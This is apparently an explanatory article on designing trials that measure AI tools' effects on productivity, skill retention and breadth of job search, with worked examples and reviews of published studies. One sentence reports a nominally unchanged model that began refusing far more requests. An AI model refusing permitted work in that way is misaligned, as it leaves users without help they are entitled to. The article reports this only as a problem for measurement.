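Besides a fair lottery, the calculation requires that the offer affect job finding only through use of the assistant. If the service also sent weekly reminders to the group with suggestions, and these alone raised job finding by 1 point, only 2 of the 3 points would be due to the assistant, and the correct estimate would be 2 ÷ 0.6 = 3.3 points. The calculation also assumes that nobody does the opposite of their assignment, using the assistant only if told not to. Finally, it assumes that one person's use doesn't change another's chances, which is doubtful when they apply for the same jobs.

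METR's recordings show how easily the first of these fails. Applying the formula to the early-2025 experiment would increase the slowdown from 19% to roughly 25%. But the recordings in which developers "did not use AI" don't count automatic code completion as AI use, and developers had it on for the vast majority of tasks where AI was allowed. So permission to use AI changed their work even when they never typed a prompt.

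Even when the assumptions hold, the 5-point estimate applies only to people whose behaviour the lottery changed. The trial does not measure the effect on the 300 who would use the assistant regardless, and who may well gain the most from it. The estimate also does not cover people who never enrolled. The 3-point estimate is often more useful for deciding whether to launch the assistant, because the service can offer it but can't make anybody use it.

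### The same problems in other fields

In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had studied AI in biosecurity, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. Many of the practitioners' difficulties resemble METR's. One wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers were too expensive. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins.

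Skill with AI also varies. An interviewee from an AI company expected a novice to gain little from a tool at first, but much more after six months of learning about it. If skilled users refuse to work without AI, the trial is left with people who benefit less from it. The practitioners suggest measuring skill at recruitment and randomizing participants separately within each skill level. This makes the two groups comparable, but the trial still excludes the people who refused to take part.

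The tool may also change during the trial. One practitioner found that a nominally unchanged model had begun to refuse far more requests. If a change reaches everyone on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result reflects a mixture of versions. Researchers can ask the provider to keep one version fixed, but it may not agree.

To keep control groups away from AI, the practitioners proposed restricted laptops, blocked websites and rewards for compliance. They also proposed an amnesty at the end of the study, when people could admit to having used AI and still be paid. Some would exclude those people's data, but that would bring back self-selection. The admissions are more useful for estimating the 10% in the formula.

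These views come from a small group, mostly in the United States, with only one member from an AI company. Their agreement is still informative, because they work on very different tasks and described much the same obstacles.

### Designs that ask less of participants

More people will give up a tool for a week than for a year, especially if they are paid well. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep AI, which suggests that the pay might have to be high, though the salaries were rough estimates and the question was hypothetical. METR suggests making the choice real by asking people what payment they would accept to lose access for a month, then actually removing it for a random subset of them. Researchers could then see whether people who demand more money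 also lose more when the tool is gone. One drawback of a short break is that any deskilling will make the tool look more useful than it is.

**Fixed tasks.** If the researcher sets the task, participants cannot withhold it. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server as fast as they could, with or without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot were 56% faster. But Becker and colleagues point out that this basic task is unlike most programming and probably resembles much of what the model was trained on.

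The choice of tasks can affect the measured gain even when the AI is equally good in every trial. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code, with each item taking an hour. If AI halves the time for code, the same work takes 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%. But if the engineer still spends four hours on each, they now produce four documents and eight pieces of code, which would have taken 12 hours before, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the work is between these two figures. A researcher who picks tasks from what people do now that they have AI will therefore tend to find a larger gain than one who picks from what they did before.

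Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI gives them less reason to withhold particular tasks from the trial. But more people will refuse to take part, because someone willing to do half their tasks without AI may not be willing to do all of them without it. The trial also loses precision. METR's trial had about 14 tasks per developer. If it had assigned AI by developer, and the correlation between tasks by the same developer were 0.2, its 800 tasks would have given about as much precision as 220 independent ones.

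The service could use an encouragement design, which leaves the assistant open to everyone and uses the lottery to decide who gets a training session or a reminder to use it. Nobody has to give up the tool, and the formula above still gives the effect of use, but the trial must be far larger. If encouragement raises use from 50% to 70%, an effect of 5 points among those it persuades becomes a difference of 1 point between the groups. Detecting that difference takes the 37,500 people in each group calculated earlier, compared with about 1,500 if everyone followed a strict assignment. The training must also not teach people to search better without the assistant. The result describes people who use the assistant because they were encouraged to, and they are probably quite unlike those who refuse to work without it.

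METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) compares two versions of the tool on a fixed task. In a pilot, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training an AI model. They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and counting only active time deals with the problem of idle waiting. However, the pilot covered only one task, METR labels the note unpolished, and the comparison cannot show how much either model helps relative to having no AI.

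The employment service could try to fill that gap with an older trial. If the first assistant added 3 points over no suggestions in that trial, and a new one adds 2 points over the first, the new one adds 5 points over no suggestions. This holds only if the first assistant would still add 3 points today, for similar users in a similar job market.

Researchers can also skip random assignment and use records of ordinary work. Kwa (2026) takes Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and infers that coding agents at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compare 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different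 times. They find that coding became more productive but that the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. Nobody in such a study has to work without AI, but firms choose when to adopt it, and early adopters may have been improving faster anyway.

The employment service can still form a control group of people who have not come to rely on the assistant, which METR can no longer do. One practitioner in Paskov's interviews noted that companies often release a product in stages because they cannot supply everybody at once. If the service draws lots for who gets the assistant first, the control group only has to wait for something it has never had. The service should still count everyone who declines to take part and ask them why. Suppose 20% decline and the trial finds an average gain of 3 points among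 the rest. If the average gain for those who declined could be anything from 0 to 10 points, the average for everybody is between 2.4 and 4.4 points.

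## Testing what users can do when the suggestions stop

To measure the skilling effect, the employment service has to switch the assistant off for some of its users and compare them with people who never had it. The result depends on what the service then asks both groups to do.

### Four tests

| Test | What a job seeker might have to do | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Find ten suitable vacancies on the usual website with the assistant off | The user does the routine task less well alone |
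| Transfer | Do the same on another website, or for somebody in another trade | What the user learned works only in familiar cases |
| Changed rule | Keep searching after local warehouses start to require a forklift licence | The user sticks to an approach that has stopped working |
| Wrong advice | Choose from ten suggestions, some of them for jobs the user cannot get | The user does not check the suggestions, or cannot |

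People can pass the same-task test from memory. After nine weeks with the assistant, a user may remember which six employers it kept suggesting and go straight to them. That memory doesn't help on a transfer test, which requires the same skill in a different task. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial of AI programming tutors, ended with a transfer test in which its 54 participants worked alone on a problem that needed the concept they had just practised but presented it differently. All three groups had practised with AI, so the trial can compare the tutors with each other but not with having no tutor.

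In a changed-rule test, the researcher should not announce the change, because noticing it is part of the skill. Both groups need the same chance to notice it, for example by seeing the same new line in the same adverts.

A wrong-advice test keeps the suggestions on and compares regular users with people who are seeing them for the first time. It must include good suggestions as well, or a user who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Suppose regular users accept 95% of good suggestions and 60% of bad ones, while newcomers accept 70% and 35%. Regular users are more trusting, but they are no worse at telling good suggestions from bad, since the gap between the two acceptance rates is 35 points in both groups. If 9 in 10 suggestions are good, regular users make the right choice 89.5% of the time and newcomers 69.5%. If only half are good, both groups score 67.5%. The share of bad suggestions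 in the test should be close to the share in real use, or the researcher should report the two acceptance rates separately.

The service can't knowingly direct unemployed people to jobs they have no chance of getting. It could instead plant the errors in a paid exercise about a fictional applicant and explain them afterwards.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A test on the day users lose the assistant measures their annoyance at losing it as well as any loss of skill. A test a month later shows what lasts, but by then they have had a month of practice without it. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues for delayed tests because doing well during practice is a poor guide to what people retain. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage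 points lower than those who had studied traditionally. To get both immediate and delayed results, the service could test different people each time, since taking a test is also practice.

The service must also decide whether to warn users before turning off the assistant. A warning gives them time to prepare, which is realistic if the service might one day withdraw the assistant, while an unannounced test is closer to a breakdown.

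If participants earn nothing for a correct answer, a low score may mean that they could not do the task or that they did not try. A bonus for correct answers gives a better measure of ability. But researchers who want to predict users' everyday behavior may prefer to omit the bonus, so that the scores also reflect lack of effort.

If the suggestion panel disappears from one group's screen and nothing changes for the control group, the disruption itself could lower the first group's scores. To account for this, the researcher can give the control group a panel that contains nothing new and remove both panels at the same time.

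The service should invite everyone it originally randomised, including people who have since found work, because the lottery does not make the people still searching in each group comparable.

### Fractions and reading without the chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Roughly half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could ask for the answer. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants had been told that the chatbot would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. The other two experiments followed the same plan, one with fractions and one with reading-comprehension questions.

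| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | Had AI earlier | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Fractions | Never had AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, repeated | Had AI earlier | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Fractions, repeated | Never had AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading | Had AI earlier | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading | Never had AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

These results are for the three final problems, and the last column is the remainder after the other two. (The project's web page gives 73% instead of 74% for the first control group.) In each experiment, extra skipping equals about half the gap in problems solved. Participants earned the same for right and wrong answers, so the skipping may reflect lower motivation more than lower ability, but nobody knows how many of the skipped problems they could have solved.

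The first experiment had a serious flaw in how it excluded people. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could solve the practice problems by copying its answers. As a result, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%), which left more weak participants in the AI group. This could account for most of the gap. If the excluded people would have solved a fifth of the final problems, including them would give 60% for the control group and 56% for the AI group, a gap of 4 points instead of 17.

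The repeat experiment, with 667 people, corrected this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. They lost 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that both groups had already seen, and removed it before the final problems. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 12. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

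The repeat gives the better estimate of the effect's size, which is a modest loss. But the test was very simple. One of the three final problems was an exact copy of a practice problem, and the test came immediately after about ten minutes of use, so it doesn't measure effects the next day or after months of use.

The repeat can also help the service plan its own test. For a score, the number of people needed in each group is

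$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{SD}^2}{\text{difference}^2}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. With an SD of 34 points, about what the repeat found, detecting a difference of 6 points takes roughly 500 people in each group.

#### Why styles of use are a weak comparison

In the repeat, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. These results don't establish that asking for answers made people do worse or that asking for hints is safe.

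But participants chose how to use the chatbot. The 12% who said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had any help from AI, so the chatbot's answers can't have caused the 12-point gap. The most likely explanation is that people who choose not to use the chatbot are more motivated or better at fractions. The same differences could also explain why participants who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, but three easy problems are a weak measure of ability and an even weaker measure of willingness to work.

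One comparison in the logic-puzzle trial in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same weakness. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, while people who had not asked solved 3.86. Slower solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

### Pupils with two kinds of tutor

Researchers have to assign the tool's behaviour randomly to find out whether hints are safer than answers. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) did this with about 1,000 pupils in Turkish high-school maths classes. One group practised with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, another used the same model instructed to give hints designed by teachers, and a control group had no AI.

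According to Fan's review, the open chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but pupils who had used it then scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam taken without it. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. These changes are proportional, so a pupil who would have scored 30 out of 100 in both practice and the exam without AI would score about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam with the open chatbot. With the guided tutor, the same pupil would score about 68 in practice.

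Anyone who judged the tools by practice scores would have approved both. Yet pupils with the guided tutor, who did more than twice as well as the control group in practice, did no better once they worked alone. Finding "no detectable loss" also does not rule out a small one. Ruling one out would require a non-inferiority margin and enough pupils to test it.

The lottery shows that the tutor's design matters, but it doesn't fully show why. Fan points out that researchers can assign pupils an interface but can't assign how they think while using it. One pupil can click through hints without reading them, while another can take a full answer and work out why it is right.

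### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

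Programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. The control group learned more even though four of its members did not finish the second task, which everyone with the assistant completed.

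The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). The control group had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin had not preregistered this comparison by question type, so it needs to be replicated. If it is, the debugging gap matters more than the average gap, because programmers who rely on AI still have to find its mistakes.

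Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, some of them during the quiz. Using AI in the quiz would hide a loss of skill, because the quiz would no longer measure what people can do without it. The researchers switched to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check that people had complied.

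All these trials involved people who were practising or learning something, so a lower score may mean that they learned less than the control group without losing any skill they already had. To find out whether suggestions weaken an existing skill, a trial needs to test people both before the suggestions start and after they stop.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) observed doctors who were already skilled in colonoscopy doing their normal work on real patients. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics introduced AI.

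But the study had no comparison group, and the detection rate depends on both how many patients have adenomas and how well doctors look for them. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from 67% to 37%, the rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in skill. Researchers can check for a shift that large and adjust for it, but several smaller changes in who came for an examination could add up. Busier schedules or more tired doctors could also lower the rate.

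Even if the introduction of AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have grown used to a machine that highlights suspicious spots and look less carefully without it. If so, warning them and monitoring their unassisted results might bring the rate back quickly, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The study is a good reason to run a trial in which some experienced doctors never get AI, but it can't show how much skill, if any, the doctors lost because of AI.

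### When users keep or gain something

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of what the programmer trial found. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A lottery decided who could use AI, and staff watched the room. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays than the control group when working without AI.

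The delayed gain on the test, about 0.21 standard deviations, is near the limit of what a trial with 211 people can distinguish from chance. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the trial tested people after a delay and made sure the control group complied. Students who had AI write for them lost their advantage by the second session, while those who used it as a tutor kept theirs. But the students chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each approach.

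In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer support agents on the job, after their company gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved about 15% more problems. When the tool broke down, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. Contractor and Reyes describe the study's evidence as consistent with learning.

Outages are useful to researchers because they happen without warning during normal work, and agents do not choose when they occur. However, the company introduced the tool in stages without randomly assigning most agents, and agents would have improved with experience anyway. An outage also tests agents on the same task the tool helped with, so they might have remembered good phrases from it without getting better at working out an unusual problem.

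In a fact-checking trial, *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One group investigated claims with an AI system that let them explore the evidence, another read the system's verdict with its sources, and a control group read unrelated news. Ten days later, the participants who returned judged some of the same claims and some new ones without AI.

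| Group | Straight after | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with AI | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Read the AI's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

The AI groups were still 8 to 9 points ahead of the control group on claims they had seen before, but there was no detectable difference on new claims. The AI groups had remembered some answers without becoming better fact-checkers, or clearly worse ones. A trial that reused only the old claims would have shown a lasting benefit without revealing that it didn't extend to new ones.

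Churina and colleagues later added 321 people who checked claims by themselves on the web. Those who came back scored 77.1% on the new claims, far above every other group. This suggests that practising alone teaches more, but people were not randomly assigned to this group, and only 46% of them came back, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. If those who did not return would have averaged 48%, the whole group would have scored about the same as the people who read the news. An average of 48% is low but not implausible, since guessing among three answers gives 33%.

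### Why the results differ

The choice of AI model cannot be the whole explanation. The programmers who learned less and the students who learned more both used GPT-4o.

The two trials gave people different goals. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and paid them according to their performance. The students also spent as long on the work with AI as without it, but said that with AI they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. An assistant that saves effort will probably do less harm if people put the saved effort into the same subject. Most job seekers are like the programmers in that they want to get the task finished.

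What users can do without the tool probably also depends on which parts of the task it leaves to them. In the fractions experiments, the chatbot could do the whole exercise that people were supposed to practise. A support agent who gets suggested replies still talks to customers and sees, many times a day, whether the replies work. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while the AI only commented on their attempts, and they improved by about one standard deviation. But more effort is not always better. In another trial that Fan reviews, students who got only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than students whose feedback told them what to change.

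Users' initial skill may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, and another in which adults with less education kept some of their gains. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers. Signs of heavy reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users but not among those who had reached elite contests. The study didn't assign users to rely on AI, so this difference may reflect who gets into elite contests more than how AI affects them.

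These explanations come mostly from comparing trials that differ in many ways. They give the employment service a reason to expect some deskilling, because its assistant does the searching and its users want to finish, but they are too weak to replace a test. The assistant could also teach people, for example by showing a welder that both shipyards and theatres hire welders.

### Does unassisted skill matter if the tool is always there?

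Few people worry that they can no longer do long division by hand. If the assistant will always be available, it seems odd to judge it by how well users do without it, and to give up a benefit today to protect a skill nobody will use.

The usual reply is that tools break down. On its own this is often a weak argument, as the invented figures for interviews per 1,000 applications show. Regular users got 5 more interviews than people who never had the assistant when it was on, and 5 fewer when it was off. If it is off for a share *q* of the time, the average effect is

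$$(1 - q) \times 5 - q \times 5$$

The average gain is still 4.9 interviews if the assistant is off 1% of the time, and it disappears only if the assistant is off half the time. When the assistant is off, a job seeker can also wait until the next day.

For an emergency doctor, one bad hour may do more harm than many good hours do good. With the same gains and losses, and a tool that is off 1% of the time, the loss would outweigh the benefit if mistakes during an outage were more than 99 times as harmful as mistakes at other times. An outage may also affect every user at once, so a struggling doctor can't call on a colleague who still has the tool. Users can also lose a tool for longer than an outage, if the supplier raises the price or they move to an employer that doesn't have it.

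Tool errors are a stronger reply, because they happen while the tool is working. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and new users catch 60 of them but regular users catch only 20. Regular users then act on 80 wrong suggestions, and new users act on 40. If a better tool made only 20 errors per 1,000 and users caught the same share of them, those numbers would fall to 16 and 8, so part of the problem shrinks as tools improve.

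A trial that measures outcomes while people use the tool already includes the harm from these errors, at least the common ones. If the assistant's users find more jobs, that result includes the effect of any bad suggestions they followed. Testing whether people can catch errors is most useful when important errors are too rare, or their harm too slow to appear, for the trial to detect, as with a missed cancer. It also helps explain a disappointing result.

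People whose job is to check the tool's output need the skill even when the tool is working. Shen and Tamkin chose debugging and code reading for their quiz partly because programmers need both to supervise AI. But doing a task and checking it are different skills. Many people can spot a bad translation that they couldn't have improved, and someone who can write a good program may approve a bad one because it looks tidy. A low score without the tool is therefore only indirect evidence that a user will miss the tool's errors, whereas a wrong-advice test measures this directly.

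Another reason to test learners without suggestions is that they need some skills to learn others. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do the fractions. By contrast, an adult who has forgotten the layout of a job website has probably lost nothing of value. Before testing, the service should decide which skills its users will need, or it may protect a skill they needed only for the website.

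### The changed-rule test

Of the four tests, researchers appear to have run the changed-rule test least. Exams and final problem sets cover the same task and, to some extent, transfer. Laboratory studies often include wrong advice but seldom compare regular users with newcomers. None of the trials above changed the rules of the task after people had got used to the tool and then compared those people with others who never had it.

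*The Forest for the Trees* (Szőcs, Zhou and Wu, 2025) comes closest. In it, 97 people played 12 rounds of a game in which they coloured a row of squares to earn points. Each round had a new scoring formula, and players had AI advice only in the middle six. Scores rose by about 8 points with the advice and fell by about 5 when it stopped. Every player had the advice, so the remaining gain of about 3 points could come from practice. Players also expected a new formula each round, so they never had to realise that an old approach had stopped working.

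The employment service could test this with a paid half-hour exercise in which the assistant is off. Each person searches for work on behalf of a fictional warehouse worker. For the first 15 minutes, applications to nearby warehouses get replies. Then the adverts start to require a forklift licence, which the worker does not have, and the replies stop. Former users of the assistant and people who never had it get the same adverts and replies, and the service counts how many applications each person sends for jobs that require the licence before trying something else. It should also ask those who keep applying what else they considered, because some will have missed the new requirement and others will have seen it but not known where else to look.

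## Measuring how widely users search for alternatives

Someone who has only ever considered one kind of employer is in trouble when that employer stops hiring. The employment service therefore has reason to measure how widely its users search, both with the assistant on and after it goes off. The website's logs allow four measures:

| Measure | What the service would count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
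| Options examined before choosing | Vacancies a person opens before each application | A glance counts as much as a careful reading |
| Choices outside the suggestions | Share of applications to vacancies the assistant did not suggest | The control group has no suggestions to go outside |
| Turning to untried options | Share of applications to occupations the person has not applied to before | The share falls as people run out of untried occupations |
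| Spread of choices | How evenly a person divides applications among occupations | The result depends on how many applications there are and how finely the service divides occupations |

The first measure should count the suggestions users open rather than all those displayed, because ten suggestions in ten occupations don't broaden a search if the user reads only the top one.

For the second, the service can have the assistant pick ten vacancies for each person in the control group and keep them hidden. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, did this with occupations in a trial of 92,098 unemployed people in Denmark. People who saw recommended occupations sent about 27% of their applications to them. The control group sent 26.5% of its applications to the occupations it would have been shown, so the recommendations redirected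 fewer than 1 application in 100.

The third measure depends on what counts as untried. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2025) counts a YouTube video as exploration if the user has never engaged with its creator. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on Facebook's video service, counts a connection as new if the user has not engaged with the creator for a set number of days. A job seeker who returns to bar work after ten years would be exploring by the second definition but not by the first.

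### Calculating the spread of choices

The usual measure of spread is entropy, in bits:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here *p* is the share of choices that go to each option. Suppose a job seeker sends ten applications to four occupations, split 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| Applications | Share *p* | log₂(1/*p*) | Share × log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.322 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.737 | 0.521 |
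| 2 | 0.2 | 2.322 | 0.464 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.322 | 0.332 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.85 |

The figure of 1.85 bits is easier to picture when converted into an effective number of options, 2 to the power *H*. Here 2^1.85 = 3.6, so the applications are as spread out as if the person had divided them equally among 3.6 occupations. Someone who sends eight applications to one occupation and two to another scores 0.72 bits, or 1.65 effective options. A plain count of occupations would give 4 for the first person and 2 for the second, and the second person's count would still be 2 if they sent nine applications to one occupation and one to the other.

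Entropy ignores how different the options are, so nursing and care work count as two occupations, just as nursing and welding do. The service should finalize its list of occupations before the trial, because a finer list gives higher scores.

Measured entropy is also too low when people make few choices. Someone who favours four occupations equally has a true entropy of 2 bits. If they send only two applications, there is a one-in-four chance that both go to the same occupation, which gives a measured entropy of 0 bits. Otherwise it is 1 bit, so the average is 0.75 bits. An assistant that led people to send fewer, better applications would appear to narrow their search even if their interests had not changed.

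Altmann and colleagues divide the number of different occupations by the number of applications, which has the opposite error of making people who apply more seem to search less widely. The same person would average 0.88 with two applications and 0.38 with ten. The service can avoid both errors by randomly sampling the same small number of applications from each person.

### Broader individuals, narrower groups

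An assistant can broaden each user's search while narrowing the group's. Suppose ten job seekers apply to only one occupation each, each a different one. An assistant then persuades them all to split their applications equally between care work and warehousing. Each person's effective number of options rises from one to two, but the group's falls from ten to two.

If everyone sends the same number of applications, the two kinds of breadth are linked exactly:

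$$\text{group entropy} = \text{average individual entropy} + \text{differences between people}$$

| | Average individual entropy | Differences between people | Group entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits (10 options) |
| With the assistant | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit (2 options) |

The service should therefore report both. For the group figure, it pools the applications of everyone with the assistant, does the same for an equal number of people in the control group, and compares the two pools. To get a confidence interval, it should repeatedly resample people rather than single applications, because one person's applications tend to be alike.

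The best-known early evidence that AI can make a group's work less varied comes from an experiment in writing fiction. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could get either one idea or up to five from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone. Unlike in the job example, the individual gain was in quality rather than breadth.

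Newer tests disagree about whether AI makes a group's ideas less varied. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed other researchers' experiments and found that people who used ChatGPT produced less varied ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) had more than 800 people think of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, though not individually more creative. One possible reason is that these participants only saw AI ideas as examples and could not ask a chatbot to generate ideas for them. AI suggestions therefore do not always narrow a group's ideas, but the risk is worth testing for.

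When many users make the same choice, whether that matters depends on what they are choosing. Nobody is worse off if everyone takes an umbrella on a wet day, but job seekers who all apply for the same vacancies reduce each other's chances of being hired.

### Job-search trials that measured breadth and employment

Several trials of automated job-search advice recorded both where people looked for work and their outcomes. Most used recommendations based on labour-market statistics, not language models.

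In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2019), 300 job seekers in Edinburgh came to a computer room once a week for twelve weeks to search real vacancies. Everyone used an ordinary search page for the first three weeks. Half were then offered a page that listed occupations related to the one they wanted, either because people often move between the two or because both need similar skills.

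The advice broadened the range of jobs people saw by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as search broadens by itself over three months of unemployment. Job interviews rose by 44%. People who had searched narrowly broadened their search and got about twice as many interviews as similar people in the control group. People who had already searched broadly became narrower, and there was no sign that they got more interviews. The researchers needed the first three weeks to separate these groups.

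Most of the extra interviews came from searching done outside the computer room, so the search page's logs would not have recorded them. There was no sign that more people found jobs, but the trial was too small to tell. Belot and colleagues add that interviews in less familiar occupations may lead to fewer offers.

The same team, Belot, Kircher and Muller, later tested automatic suggestions on long-term unemployed people in the UK. The abstract of *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* reports that people given suggestions included more occupations in their search. It also reports positive effects on finding a stable job and reaching an earnings threshold, and these effects were statistically significant among people who searched at least once. Looking only at those people is fair as long as the offer of suggestions did not influence who searched.

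#### Opposite changes in breadth, similar gains in work

The Danish trial casts doubt on breadth of search as a measure of success. Unemployed people had to visit the official job website every week, and Altmann and colleagues changed what these users saw there. One group saw up to three recommended occupations. Another saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen. A third saw both, and a control group saw only general information.

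Over the next four weeks, people with recommendations shifted some applications away from their chosen occupations. The number of different occupations per application hardly changed, from 0.500 to 0.504, which could be chance. People who saw vacancy numbers concentrated more on their chosen occupations, and the same measure fell to 0.494. Although these small shifts were in opposite directions, in places where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, both groups worked and earned about 8.5% to 9.5% more over the following year than people without it.

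Both groups applied to occupations with 7% to 8% more vacancies per job seeker. Where people searched seems to have mattered more than how widely. A service that judged the vacancy numbers only by how widely people searched would have rejected advice that helped.

#### When too many people get the same advice

The gains disappeared where most people had advice. Altmann and colleagues could see this because they randomised places as well as people. In 10 Danish municipalities nobody received advice, in 44 of them 60% of job seekers did, and in another 44 of them 90% did. Since people also look for work nearby, the researchers calculated the share *s* of job seekers with advice in each municipality and its neighbours. For someone who saw recommended occupations, their straight-line estimate works out as

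$$\text{extra hours worked in a year} = 82 - 100 \times s$$

compared with a person without advice in a place where nobody had any. The gain is 32 hours if half of local job seekers receive advice and almost nothing if 80% do. A second analysis, which groups places into bands, shows a steeper fall, from 76 hours where fewer than half had advice to about 9 where between half and three-quarters did. The exact path is uncertain, but on both estimates a full launch would help far less than a small trial suggests.

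People with similar profiles got similar recommendations and competed with each other. In places where advice was common, they applied to occupations that attracted more of the other advised job seekers. Job seekers without advice did no worse, and may even have gained a little because others applied elsewhere. If the researchers had compared everyone who saw recommended occupations with the control group, they would have found no clear difference after a year, because most participants lived where advice was common.

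*Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, by Gautier, Muller and colleagues, studies another Danish programme, which offered job-search assistance. According to the abstract, non-participants in the trial regions found work more slowly after the programme began than people in other regions did. The paper's model implies that launching the programme nationwide would do more harm than good, although a standard cost-benefit calculation based on the trial would support doing so.

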